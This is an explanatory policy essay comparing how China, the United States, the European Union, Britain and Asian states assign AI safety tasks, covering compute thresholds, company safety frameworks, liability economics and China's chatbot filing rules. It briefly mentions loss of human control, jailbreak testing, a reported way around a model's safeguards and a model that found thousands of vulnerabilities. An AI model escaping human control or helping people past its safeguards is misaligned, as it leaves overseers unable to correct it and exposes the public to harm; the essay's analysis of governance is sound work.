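# How China, the United States, the European Union, Britain and other countries divide responsibility for AI safety between state and industry

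## Which safety tasks have to be divided, and who can do them

AI safety governance consists of the rules, tests and legal powers that companies and states use to try to keep artificial intelligence from causing severe harm. Countries divide this work differently. In China, a company must file its chatbot with the authorities before offering it to the public. The American federal government asks companies for early access to new models, but companies may decline. European Union law imposes binding duties backed by fines. Britain runs a testing institute that has no power to demand access to models, while Japan, South Korea and Singapore rely on light statutes and guidance that officials can revise.

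The arguments concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Such a model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and operate a computer, so its developer (the company that trains it) cannot foresee everything people will do with it. Catastrophic risk is the chance that a model causes mass casualties, or damage in the billions of dollars or more, through misuse, accident or loss of human control.

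### How a law picks out a frontier model

Legislators need a way to identify potentially dangerous models before anyone has tested them, and most have settled on counting the arithmetic used in training. Training a model means adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions improve. Each addition or multiplication in that process is one floating-point operation, or FLOP. The count measures total computation, not speed. A compute threshold is a total above which legal duties apply. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) traces the idea to scaling laws, the observed pattern that models trained with more computation become more capable. The threshold therefore uses computation as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for danger.

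Engineers often estimate a model's total training compute by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text, and then by six. For a model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, that gives 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer would face the European Union's heaviest duties, which start at 10²⁵ FLOP, but the model would fall well short of the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in California and New York. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine American, European and industry schemes by the Washington think tank CSIS, puts three models above 10²⁶ FLOP as of May 2026 and around fifteen between the two thresholds.

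Compute has several advantages as a threshold for regulation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned after vetoing a stricter bill, notes that there are fairly authoritative ways to measure compute, that a developer can estimate it before building the model, and that data centre operators may be able to check it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that only a few companies can carry out a frontier training run, so everyone else escapes the burden. That argument is weakening. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028. A fixed threshold would by then cover many models that are far from the frontier.

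A dangerous model that falls below the threshold is the worse failure. The research group Epoch AI scores models on a single capability index. The March 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and scores about 126. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about a fifth as much computation and scores 139. GPT-4 is therefore above the European threshold, while DeepSeek-R1, the stronger model, is below it.

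*Beyond Training* (2026) points out that the existing thresholds also ignore inference, the computation a model does while answering, although a developer can make a model more capable by letting it work for longer. Developers supply the compute figures themselves, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found no independent technical check on them in any of the three jurisdictions it examined. Outsiders cannot always estimate the compute themselves. Epoch AI, for example, has no estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

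Thresholds are still worth having. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* would use them as an initial filter to decide, with little effort, whom to examine more closely, and that seems right. But someone then has to do the closer examination.

### What a safety framework contains

The developer most often does these safety tasks. A safety framework is a developer's written plan for finding dangerous capabilities in its models and responding to them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025.

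Under the usual framework, the developer names capabilities that would make a model dangerous, and its staff test for them at set times. In the policy of Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, one such capability is significantly helping people with an undergraduate science background to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If a model comes close to having a named capability, the developer tightens security against theft of the weights (the model's trained parameters) and limits what users can get out of the model. If these safeguards are not ready, the developer holds the model back. OpenAI uses two thresholds, requiring safeguards before deployment for a "High" capability and during development for a "Critical" one.

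All twelve frameworks describe deployment safeguards, but only nine contain conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Only seven express an intention to draw out the model's full capabilities during testing. This is a serious gap, because a weak test can miss the capabilities that are supposed to trigger these measures. None of the twelve frameworks came from a Chinese developer. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, along with France's Mistral, among the companies that had signed the Seoul commitments of 2024 but had not yet published a framework.

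A framework of this kind is a form of self-assessment in which the developer writes the rules, runs the tests and judges the results. The developer can also change the rules, as Anthropic did when it overhauled its policy in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes the earlier version as tying capability levels to required safeguards and including a commitment to pause development. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) centres on a safety roadmap, risk reports and external review.

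Legislators have nevertheless built on these documents. California's statute requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, and CSIS found some version of this requirement in all nine schemes. Companies still choose much of the content.

### The tasks and their possible holders

A framework covers part of the work. From the start of a project to its aftermath, someone has to:

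1. Set the acceptable risk, that is, decide how much danger the public should bear for the sake of a new model.
2. Test the model for dangerous capabilities, and test whether its safeguards hold.
3. Check the developer's claims, by repeating its tests or reading its records.
4. Decide on release. Where someone other than the developer must agree before the public gets the model, there is a release gate.
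5. Watch training and internal deployment, which is the developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release.
6. Report incidents to somebody who can act on them.
7. Stop a dangerous project. This takes a power to stop: legal authority to halt the training, use or release of a model.
8. Pay for harm after it happens. The duty to do so is liability, and courts enforce it.

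The developer is the obvious candidate for most of these tasks, since its staff have the model, the logs and the expertise, but it also has a conflict of interest because it wants to launch the product. CSIS reports that Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped to lead the drafting of the EU's code of practice for developers, is among those who insist that companies should not "grade their own homework". A private auditor has some independence, though less if the developer picks the auditor. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its oversight trust the power to approve the company's choice of external reviewers, which reduces the company's control over that choice but does not remove it.

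Governments can do the testing through a safety institute, a public body that studies frontier models but is not a regulator. Britain has the AI Security Institute, and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release. Testing under these agreements depends on the developer's consent. A regulator, such as the EU's AI Office, can demand documents and impose fines, but it has to find staff who understand the models as well as the companies do.

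The best reason to give security agencies a part is that they know things about cyberattacks that they cannot share. Under a presidential order of June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered" frontier models. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) stresses that this gives the decision to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian regulator. The drawback is secrecy. The White House finalised its testing framework in August but had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reviewed the arrangement.

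Courts usually arrive last, when somebody sues. They can restrain a government as well as a company, which matters once governments begin giving orders.

### One model in several countries

A company about to train the model from the worked example, at 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would not need a licence for the training run from the Chinese, EU, British or US federal government. If it planned to sell the model in Europe, it would have to assess and reduce the model's risks, because the model is above the European computation threshold. A Chinese developer needs an internal ethics committee, and some high-risk projects go to experts convened by government departments, according to the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*. The model is too small for California's frontier statute, but a successor trained with five times the computation would be covered if the developer also had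 $500 million in annual revenue.

Months before launching a model, the company uses it to work on the company's own software. Almost no one outside the company oversees this use, because China's filing system applies to services for the public and the American early-access scheme is tied to release.

The next task is testing. Developers that have signed the EU's code bring in outside evaluators, unless the new model is similar to one that is already safe enough or they can't find anyone qualified. American developers may voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The British institute tests what developers agree to show it.

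The countries differ most visibly in who controls release. Chinese authorities control it through a required filing, and local regulators have acted against services that skipped it. Elsewhere the developer decides, at least on paper. Pillsbury notes that the American order expressly creates no mandatory licensing. Yet within the month, a developer launched its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request, and told the government who they were. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) quotes the company calling this a "short-term step". Conner describes the system that has developed since then as de facto licensing.

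Suppose someone later uses the model to help shut down part of a power grid. A signatory of the European code has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. California's statute usually allows fifteen days for a model large enough to be covered, but only 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Victims can sue in any of these places. The company's location strongly affects whether anyone can make it switch the model off.

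### Where the developers are

A state can command a company based in its own territory. It can close its market to a foreign company's model or fine the company's local subsidiary, but otherwise it can mostly only make requests.

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone, and customers in London and Paris lost a service because of a US government decision. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes the reason for the order, which was a reported way around Fable's safeguards, but says the company is complying. The directive ended on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert. Mayer Brown describes the department's legal theory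 as novel, and one American customer with employees in Canada asked a court to throw the directive out.

Only the United States and China have much of this leverage. Epoch AI's index, with data to December 2025, shows that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States and that Chinese models were seven months behind on average. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as both American and British. Caixin Global (2026) reports Stanford University figures showing that American organisations produced 50 of the top models of 2025 and Chinese organisations produced 30. Poleg charts Epoch AI's data to August 2026 and finds that the two countries account for nearly all the estimated training compute of frontier models.

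Chinese developers have kept close to American ones in model performance. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in October 2026 on an index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. But China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

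Moonshot also announced that it would publish the model's weights for anyone to download, which weakens the advantage China has from the company being based there. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 because customers used it through a service Anthropic controlled. Beijing could order Moonshot to close its own service, but Moonshot could not recall copies people had already downloaded.

The table gives the main holder of each task in late 2026. "Institute" means a safety institute. "Stop" means taking a model out of use or off the market, not halting its training.

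| Regime | Set risk | Test | Check claims | Decide release | Watch inside | Receive reports | Stop | Award damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | State | Developer | Regulator | Regulator | Ethics committee | Regulator | Regulator | Courts |
| US, federal | Developer | Developer, institute | Institute, NSA | Developer (disputed) | Developer | No duty | Commerce (disputed) | Courts |
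| US, states | Developer | Developer | Auditor (Illinois) | Developer | Developer | State agency | Courts | Courts |
| European Union | Developer, regulator | Developer, evaluators | Regulator | Developer | Developer | Regulator | Regulator | Courts |
| United Kingdom | Developer | Developer, institute | Institute | Developer | Developer | No duty | None specific | Courts |
| Japan, South Korea, Singapore | State guidance | Developer | Ministry (Korea) | Developer | Developer | Varies | Ministry (Korea) | Courts |

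## What a regime must do to prevent a catastrophe

How well a country guards against catastrophe depends partly on how its laws define one. American state legislators use deaths and financial damage to define the disasters a developer must plan against. According to CSIS, the laws of California, New York and Illinois and a bill in Massachusetts set the threshold at 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while a Michigan bill sets it at 100 deaths. S.B. 1047, the stricter Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set the damage threshold at $500 million. European law uses the broader term "serious incident", mainly to determine what a developer must report. The term covers the death of one person, a serious cybersecurity breach and a violation of fundamental rights, among other harms.

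Researchers often use a much higher threshold. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, reserves the word "catastrophic" for harm on the scale of several million deaths, tens of thousands of times the Californian figure, or a severe disruption of the global order. One of the six risks Chin examines is gradual loss of control, in which people hand decisions to AI systems until they can no longer take them back. A threshold of deaths or dollars fits that risk badly because there may be no single event whose harm can be counted.

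The size of the harm affects which remedies work. A large developer could pay for $1 billion of damage, so a court can make it bear the whole loss, but no company could pay for several million deaths.

### Lawsuits or rules

A state can make a company careful by letting victims sue it after an accident, or by telling it beforehand what to do. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) identifies four factors that determine which works better. He was writing about accidents in general, but each factor applies to frontier models.

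Liability has an advantage when the company knows more about the risk than the government does, because the prospect of paying damages leads the company to look for the cheapest effective precautions, and no official has to work out what they are. Developers know more about their models than governments do, but their knowledge is limited. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) points out that dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, and that users can make a model more capable after release by training it further or connecting it to tools. Years after OpenAI released GPT-3, a user found a string of letters that made it malfunction.

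Another factor is whether the company can pay. The case for regulation grows stronger as the possible harm outgrows the company's assets.

Shavell also considers whether anyone would sue, because a company that expects to escape a lawsuit has less reason to take care. Suppose an anonymous attacker used a model from one of three companies, each equally likely to be the source. Courts traditionally hold a defendant liable only if it more likely than not caused the harm. Each company has a one-in-three chance of being the cause, so none would be held liable.

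The last factor is administrative cost, which is usually lower under liability than under regulation because courts hear cases only after someone is harmed, while regulators must pay inspectors every year. This advantage shrinks when the potential harm is very large. A regulator costing $1 billion a year would pay for itself if it cut the yearly risk of a $1 trillion loss by a tenth of a percentage point.

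Shavell concludes that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment need direct constraints. His companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), finds that neither regulation nor liability is always better. It generally helps to use both, because regulators lack information and the threat of lawsuits gives too weak an incentive.

### When the company cannot pay

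Economists call a company judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages a court might award. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) gives the simplest case, in which someone with $30,000 causes $100,000 of harm. That person loses $30,000, the same as if the harm had been $30,000, so the other $70,000 does not affect how careful they are.

In Shavell's model, *x* is spending on care, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident at that level of care, *L* the harm and *y* the company's assets. Society does best when *x* + *p*(*x*)*L* is as small as possible. If *y* is less than *L*, a company concerned only with its expected wealth minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*y* instead.

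In an invented example, a developer with $100 billion in assets has a model that could do $1 trillion of harm. A precaution costing $2 billion a year would cut the yearly risk of that harm from 1% to 0.5%. Society's expected loss would fall from $10 billion a year to $5 billion, which is more than the precaution costs. But the developer can lose only its $100 billion, so its own expected loss would fall from $1 billion a year to $0.5 billion, and it would decline to spend the $2 billion. It would need $400 billion in assets for the precaution to pay for itself.

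That calculation assumes strict liability, under which the company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Shavell found that the problem is milder under negligence, where a company that has taken proper care pays nothing. If a court would accept the $2 billion precaution as proper care, buying it removes the developer's whole expected loss of $1 billion. The developer still declines, because the precaution costs more than that, but it would now need only $200 billion in assets for the purchase to make financial sense.

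Besides taking too little care, the company may take on projects it should leave alone. Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. Such a company will also be reluctant to buy insurance. Full cover for the developer above, before it takes the precaution, would cost at least $10 billion a year, and nine-tenths of that would pay for losses the developer would never bear. Proposals to repair liability, such as compulsory insurance, try to close this gap between the losses a company can cause and those it would bear.

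The model's prediction is less stark when it accounts for more of what executives and owners could lose. Executives have reputations and families, and they would live through the catastrophe too. The company's future profits are also at stake, so "assets" should include everything its owners could lose. Even then, the owners' losses stop growing long before the public's do.

### Seven criteria

If liability is too weak for the largest harms, other parts of the regime have to compensate. Anderljung and colleagues propose three building blocks for frontier regulation: a process for setting safety standards, ways for regulators to see what developers are doing, and ways to make developers comply. Staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft were among the 24 authors, yet the paper concludes that self-regulation is unlikely to be enough. The paper also acknowledges that regulation can strengthen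 established companies, so this conclusion is not necessarily against those companies' interests.

These building blocks and Shavell's analysis suggest seven criteria for judging a national regime:

1. Officials can see models before release and during internal use.
2. Someone independent of the developer checks its safety claims.
3. Some authority can stop a dangerous model fast.
4. The developer has a reason to take care even when the possible harm exceeds its assets.
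5. Reports of near misses reach people who can act on them.
6. The regime withstands capture by industry and changes of government.
7. It reaches beyond the country's borders.

Standards have no criterion of their own, because a standard does little unless somebody can check and enforce it.

Officials need to see a model early because much of the danger comes before launch. Thieves can steal the model during development, staff use it inside the company, and the developer may never sell it. Anderljung and colleagues therefore consider licences for development as well as release. They cite two American precedents. An experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before test flights, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government and accept inspections. Disclosure duties, audits and whistleblower protections are lighter ways to get some of the same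 information.

The worked example implies that a regime needs independent checks, because a developer that would lose money on a precaution has a motive to decide it is unnecessary. Developers' performance gives little reason to waive those checks. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, graded nine developers in July. Anthropic came first with a C+, and no company got more than a D+ for its preparations against existential risk. Legislators have found outside checks hard to pass. CSIS records that drafts of the California and New York laws required third-party evaluation but the final texts did not, though the Illinois law does.

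The argument for a power to stop a model's release or use is that a developer may not be cautious enough to do so voluntarily. In April 2026 Anthropic kept Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, from the public and gave it only to vetted organisations. CSIS notes that no authority could have compelled that decision, and that another company might have chosen differently. S.B. 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, but none of the newer state bills has this provision. It can also be unclear who has the power to stop a model inside a company. The Future of Life Institute could not tell which body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of the executives.

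The regime must also be able to use this power quickly. In February 2023 Meta announced its LLaMA model and gave the weights to approved researchers. Within a week, according to Anderljung and colleagues, users had posted the weights on several websites. An order to withdraw a model is of little use once its weights have spread this way.

Higher damages cannot correct the developer's incentives, because the developer already stands to lose everything it has. A penalty for skipping the precaution can correct them, because a regulator can impose it without waiting for a catastrophe. In the example, the precaution leaves the developer $1.5 billion a year worse off. A yearly fine above that amount would change the decision if the regulator were certain to catch the omission. If the regulator caught it half the time, the fine would have to exceed $3 billion, which the developer could still pay.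 Regulators can also threaten to bar a developer from the market or an executive from running a company.

Near misses matter because catastrophes are too rare to learn from. If the yearly risk is 1%, the chance of ten years without a disaster is about 90%. Halving the risk raises that chance only to about 95%, so a decade without a disaster is almost no evidence that a precaution worked. Smaller failures happen more often and can reveal the same weaknesses. The European code calls for a report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, whereas Michigan's bill would let the developer decide whether and how to report. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a study of 24 countries, finds that fewer than 30% have fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

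Capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Anderljung and colleagues warn that an agency short of expertise is more exposed to capture because its officials must rely on what companies tell them. Their remedies include making officials wait before taking industry jobs and rotating staff between posts. A change of government can undo a regime more quickly than capture can. The US federal government has taken three positions in under three years, none of them passed by Congress as a statute. President Biden's 2023 executive order centred on AI risk. The Trump administration turned to removing rules, and then, after Mythos, set up voluntary testing in June 2026.

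Finally, even a country that supervises its own developers perfectly can suffer an attack by someone using a foreign model. A country without frontier developers can extend its reach to foreign models by controlling its own market and cooperating with other states. The World Internet Conference also finds clear gaps in the exchange of risk information across borders and in joint exercises.

### What the national indices measure

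Several organisations already score countries on AI safety. The *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), which Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences introduces, covers 40 countries. It gives the United States 76.0 points out of 100, Britain 74.6, China 72.7, South Korea 70.3, Japan 66.6, Singapore 65.1, France 54.5 and Germany 49.4. It does not score the European Union separately.

These scores are little help in judging who could prevent a catastrophe, because none of the index's twelve dimensions measures whether anyone can stop a model. The dimensions include safety publications, patents, attendance at international meetings and the existence of a safety institute, so a country can rise in the table by publishing more papers. The most telling result is that the index found no government strategy on existential risk in any of the 40 countries.

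The World Internet Conference's study, which Zeng co-led with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, comes closer. It uses 22 indicators, with information up to 31 August 2026, and finds most countries fairly well prepared in their institutions but weaker in technical evaluation, verification and accountability. It does not rank countries or cover military AI. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) is broader still, combining government policy, the work of civil society and general conditions for responsible AI, so a country can score well without being well protected against catastrophe.

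The company grades may be more informative about regimes than the country scores. The Future of Life Institute gives Anthropic a C+ and xAI an F, though both are American, so the American arrangements evidently leave a company free to be much less careful than another. It is harder to compare countries using these grades, because ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing and a company that publishes little will score badly whatever it does in private.

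### Objections to the criteria

The criteria conflict. An official who can halt a model overnight can also do so for a bad reason. A company that reports a near miss may be handing evidence to people who will later sue it. The more a regulator knows about a model, the more a spy can steal from the regulator. Rules that survive an election may also stay in force long after the technology has made them obsolete. No country can do as well as possible on all seven criteria, so a country may score low on one because it scores high on another.

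No AI catastrophe has tested any of these regimes, so the criteria rest on economic theory and on experience with other dangers. The calculation about quiet decades also applies to these regimes, because a country would probably have a clean record so far whether it met all seven criteria or none.

Excess caution can also do harm. In the worked example, the $2 billion precaution is worth buying only if it cuts the yearly risk by more than 0.2 percentage points. Nobody can measure the risk of an AI catastrophe that finely, so a regulator could easily order a precaution that achieves less. Anderljung and colleagues also worry that poorly targeted rules would burden safety research itself.

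*An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) argues that some useful projects never start because courts make mistakes and companies cannot predict what they will have to pay. Safety standards set in advance can reduce that uncertainty, and in some situations the paper supports exempting companies that meet the standard from lawsuits altogether. The argument applies where society gains more from an activity than the company does. This may well be true of frontier models, but society could also lose far more than the company does. If the standard is poor, the exemption removes one of the few remaining reasons for a company to do more than the standard requires.

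Anderljung and colleagues would reserve licensing for cases where evidence suggests possible large-scale harm and lighter rules look inadequate. In 2023 they thought licensing could be excessive for the models then available. That judgement is hard to apply to Mythos, which reportedly found thousands of vulnerabilities across major operating systems.

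## China: the party-state sets the rules and firms carry them out

Since August 2023, China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have required companies to satisfy the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, before offering the public a chatbot. The measures also commit the state to giving development and security equal weight. The Chinese word for security, *anquan*, also means safety, and officials apply it to very different dangers. In September 2026 the minister of state security named six main risks from AI, including a threat to the country's political regime, according to *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026).

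Officials present the arrangement as a way to plan for growth and danger together. Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session in April 2025 that China should build systems to monitor AI, warn of risks early and respond to emergencies, as Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) recount in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. The State Council then promised in a white paper "agile governance, tiered management, and rapid, effective response" for technologies such as AI. On this view, a government that plans an industry's growth is well placed to foresee its dangers and can act without waiting for victims to sue.

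China did write its rules quickly. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published a draft of the Interim Measures on generative AI in April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the final text in July. The European Union took more than four years to go from proposing an AI law to imposing binding duties on general-purpose models. Chinese officials softened the measures between the draft and the final text. The draft would have required companies to guarantee that their training data was accurate, while the final version requires them to take effective measures to improve its accuracy.

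This case also shows how a state can deal with judgment-proof companies, which could not pay for the harm they cause. A regulator that controls access to a market of more than a billion people can make a precaution a condition of doing business, even if the company would lose money on it. This works only if the regulator demands the right precaution, and China's filing rules were not written to prevent catastrophes.

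The state sets conditions for AI companies but does not run their laboratories or choose their projects. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* finds that private companies drive development, that frontier developers are pursuing different specialised models, and that local governments are competing to attract them.

### Steps before a public launch

The filing duty in Article 17 of the Interim Measures covers services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this includes almost any chatbot open to the public. China sets no compute threshold here, so a chatbot with a large audience needs to file however little computation went into it.

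The company begins with a security assessment, which it can do itself or hire an outside firm to do. The national standard for these assessments, GB/T 45654-2025, covers 31 risks in five groups: content safety, discrimination, unfair commercial conduct, violations of individual rights, and unreliable service. It applies from the collection of training data to monitoring after launch. The standard is formally a recommendation, but it gives details for requirements that the binding Measures state only in general terms, so a company that ignores it puts its filing at risk.

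The 2024 technical document that preceded the standard shows how concrete the tests are. The company must sample each source of training data and reject a source if more than 5% of the sample is illegal or harmful. It must also keep a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Staff draw 1,000 questions from the bank at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. A second set contains questions the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of them. A third set, meant to discourage companies from building a chatbot that refuses everything, contains questions on subjects such as Chinese politics and history that the model should answer, and it may refuse no more than 5% of them.

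The company sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, along with its keyword list, test questions and rules for labelling data. Officials there test the model with their own questions before the file goes to the national office. A company that builds a product on someone else's filed model goes through a lighter registration process.

Since September 2025, providers have also had to label what their models produce. In many cases the label must be visible or audible to users, and the file must also carry a hidden label in its metadata. Labels help against fraud and fake news but do not reduce the danger from a model that can design a pathogen. Regulators still give them much of their attention. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that labelling and new rules for particular sectors drove an increase in enforcement in 2026.

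Oversight continues after launch. A provider that finds illegal output must stop it, correct the model and tell the authorities. It must also explain its training data and algorithms to inspectors who ask. In December 2026, the Ministry of Public Security announced that more than 60% of the AI companies the police had inspected that year had problems with training data, and that over 200 services had failed to implement the country's cybersecurity protection scheme (Faisal, 2026, *China's Police Found Training-Data Problems at Over 60% of the AI Firms*). The ministry did not say how many companies the police had inspected, so the 60% could reflect an industry-wide failing or a police focus on a small group of suspect companies, but it does show that passing the filing stage does not guarantee good practice.

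### Models outside the filing system

Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts companies, universities and research bodies that develop or use generative AI but do not provide it as a service to the public in mainland China.

Drawing the line at public release makes sense for most consumer harms, because a chatbot can't defraud the public before people can use it. It works poorly for catastrophic risk, because a model that helps write its successor may do its most consequential work inside the company. Ethics committees and expert reviews give the state some view of research, although the committees are part of the developers' own organisations.

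The rules also work poorly for open weights. The Measures regulate services, and a company that posts a model's weights for anyone to download is not obviously providing one. The regulator can make the company's own chatbot refuse a question, but a user who downloads the weights can retrain the model or remove the filters around it. ChinaTalk's *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots* noted that researchers could download Chinese base models, which have not been trained to act as chatbots, and find less political censorship in them. Refusals about weapons would have the same weakness.

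### The agencies

The CAC is the most powerful agency when AI models are released, and its background is in controlling information. Lingua Sinica's *china chatbot 26* says the CAC sits directly under the Communist Party's Propaganda Department and that the Party's definitions of safety make up a substantial part of its tests for AI models. The CAC issued the Interim Measures jointly with six other bodies, including the police, the industry ministry and the national planning commission, but companies file with the CAC.

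The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) promotes the technology industry and has technical institutes that evaluate models. One of them, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), runs regular safety tests. Detailed standards come from TC260, a committee that had long written China's cybersecurity standards. The police handle cybersecurity compliance and crime.

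The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, describes itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). It brings existing organisations together and has no check of its own that models must pass before release.

Under this division, the CAC can refuse a launch, but its expertise is in content, and much of the ability to test for dangerous capabilities lies in other bodies. Beijing could fix that fairly easily by requiring the CAC to act on those bodies' results, but the industry ministry's latest project does little to supply results on dangerous capabilities. In July 2026 one of the ministry's research centres began recruiting companies and experts to build a safety benchmark, a standard set of tests for comparing models. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen,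 2026) lists its six dimensions as content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the national standard, so it probably tests compliance with the existing list. It will include attempts to "jailbreak" models, or trick them past their safeguards. These tests are useful against misuse, but they measure how well a model refuses and reveal little about what it could do if the refusals failed.

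### Catastrophic risk in official documents

Chinese authorities take catastrophic risk seriously on paper. TC260 and the national computer emergency team published the first AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. It separates risks inherent in the technology from those arising from its use and wider effects on society. The risks it covers include help with biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons, and loss of human control. Version 2.0, published in September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its governing principles. It also proposed grading risks by how a system is used, how widely it is used and how intelligent it is.

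The framework is guidance, so developers can legally ignore it. It has influence through the standards TC260 later writes, the most detailed of which so far concerns content. Version 3.0 of the framework came out in September 2026. The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) reports that Beijing released the update quietly while rejecting a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to slow frontier development worldwide. An analyst at the research group Omdia told the paper that China regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability". In November officials announced standards meant to cover models from development to deployment. If these become compulsory and cover dangerous capabilities, they could give regulators a role in the period that the filing rules miss.

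State-linked researchers have gone further than the regulators. In November 2025 CAICT reported tests of fifteen code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series, and rated two as high risk. One of its concerns was how often people without professional training could get complete attack code from a model. That is close to what a frontier developer's safety framework should measure, which is how much the model adds to an amateur's abilities.

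The non-profit Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published a full model framework in July 2025. It sets "yellow lines", which call for stronger protection and more oversight before work continues, and "red lines", which can trigger limits on further development or release. A model crosses one red line if it lowers the barriers to acquiring and spreading harmful biological agents. The developer tests for this with question sets such as WMDP-Bio, which covers knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and LAB-Bench, which covers practical biology research.

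The laboratory also tested about 20 Chinese and Western models. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote in his newsletter Import AI that its results and concerns were similar to those of Western researchers, and concluded that China cares about the same risks. Lingua Sinica objected that the CAC's tests include a great deal of political content. Clark is right about the laboratory, whose researchers worry about bioweapons and loss of control, but Lingua Sinica is right about the CAC, which is the body Chinese companies file with.

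The November 2026 World Internet Conference study suggests that this research is reaching policy advisers. Its contributors included staff from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei and CAICT. For harms that would be widespread and hard to reverse, the study recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, setting thresholds in advance and keeping the option to shut a system down. It says it represents no country's position, so it is better evidence of expert opinion than of government plans.

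### An emergency plan for AI

Emergency planning may be the most likely way for these ideas to enter Chinese law. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. An existing law divides emergency work into four phases: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery. TC260's guidelines for generative AI services use the same phases, set four levels of severity, and recommend automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

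Zhang and colleagues argue that this system is weakest before anything goes wrong. They compare the problem to fire safety, putting better building codes ahead of better fire escapes. They propose requiring frontier developers to test for catastrophic risks and keep safety frameworks, which they call frontier safety policies. A developer would write its framework in the prevention phase. During monitoring, it would run the framework's tests at fixed intervals, and a result close to a threshold would serve as an early warning.

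The proposal suits Chinese administration because regulators would be filling a gap in a system they already operate. They already set numerical pass marks for models in the content standard. They could go beyond American practice by setting the capability thresholds themselves, instead of letting each company choose its own.

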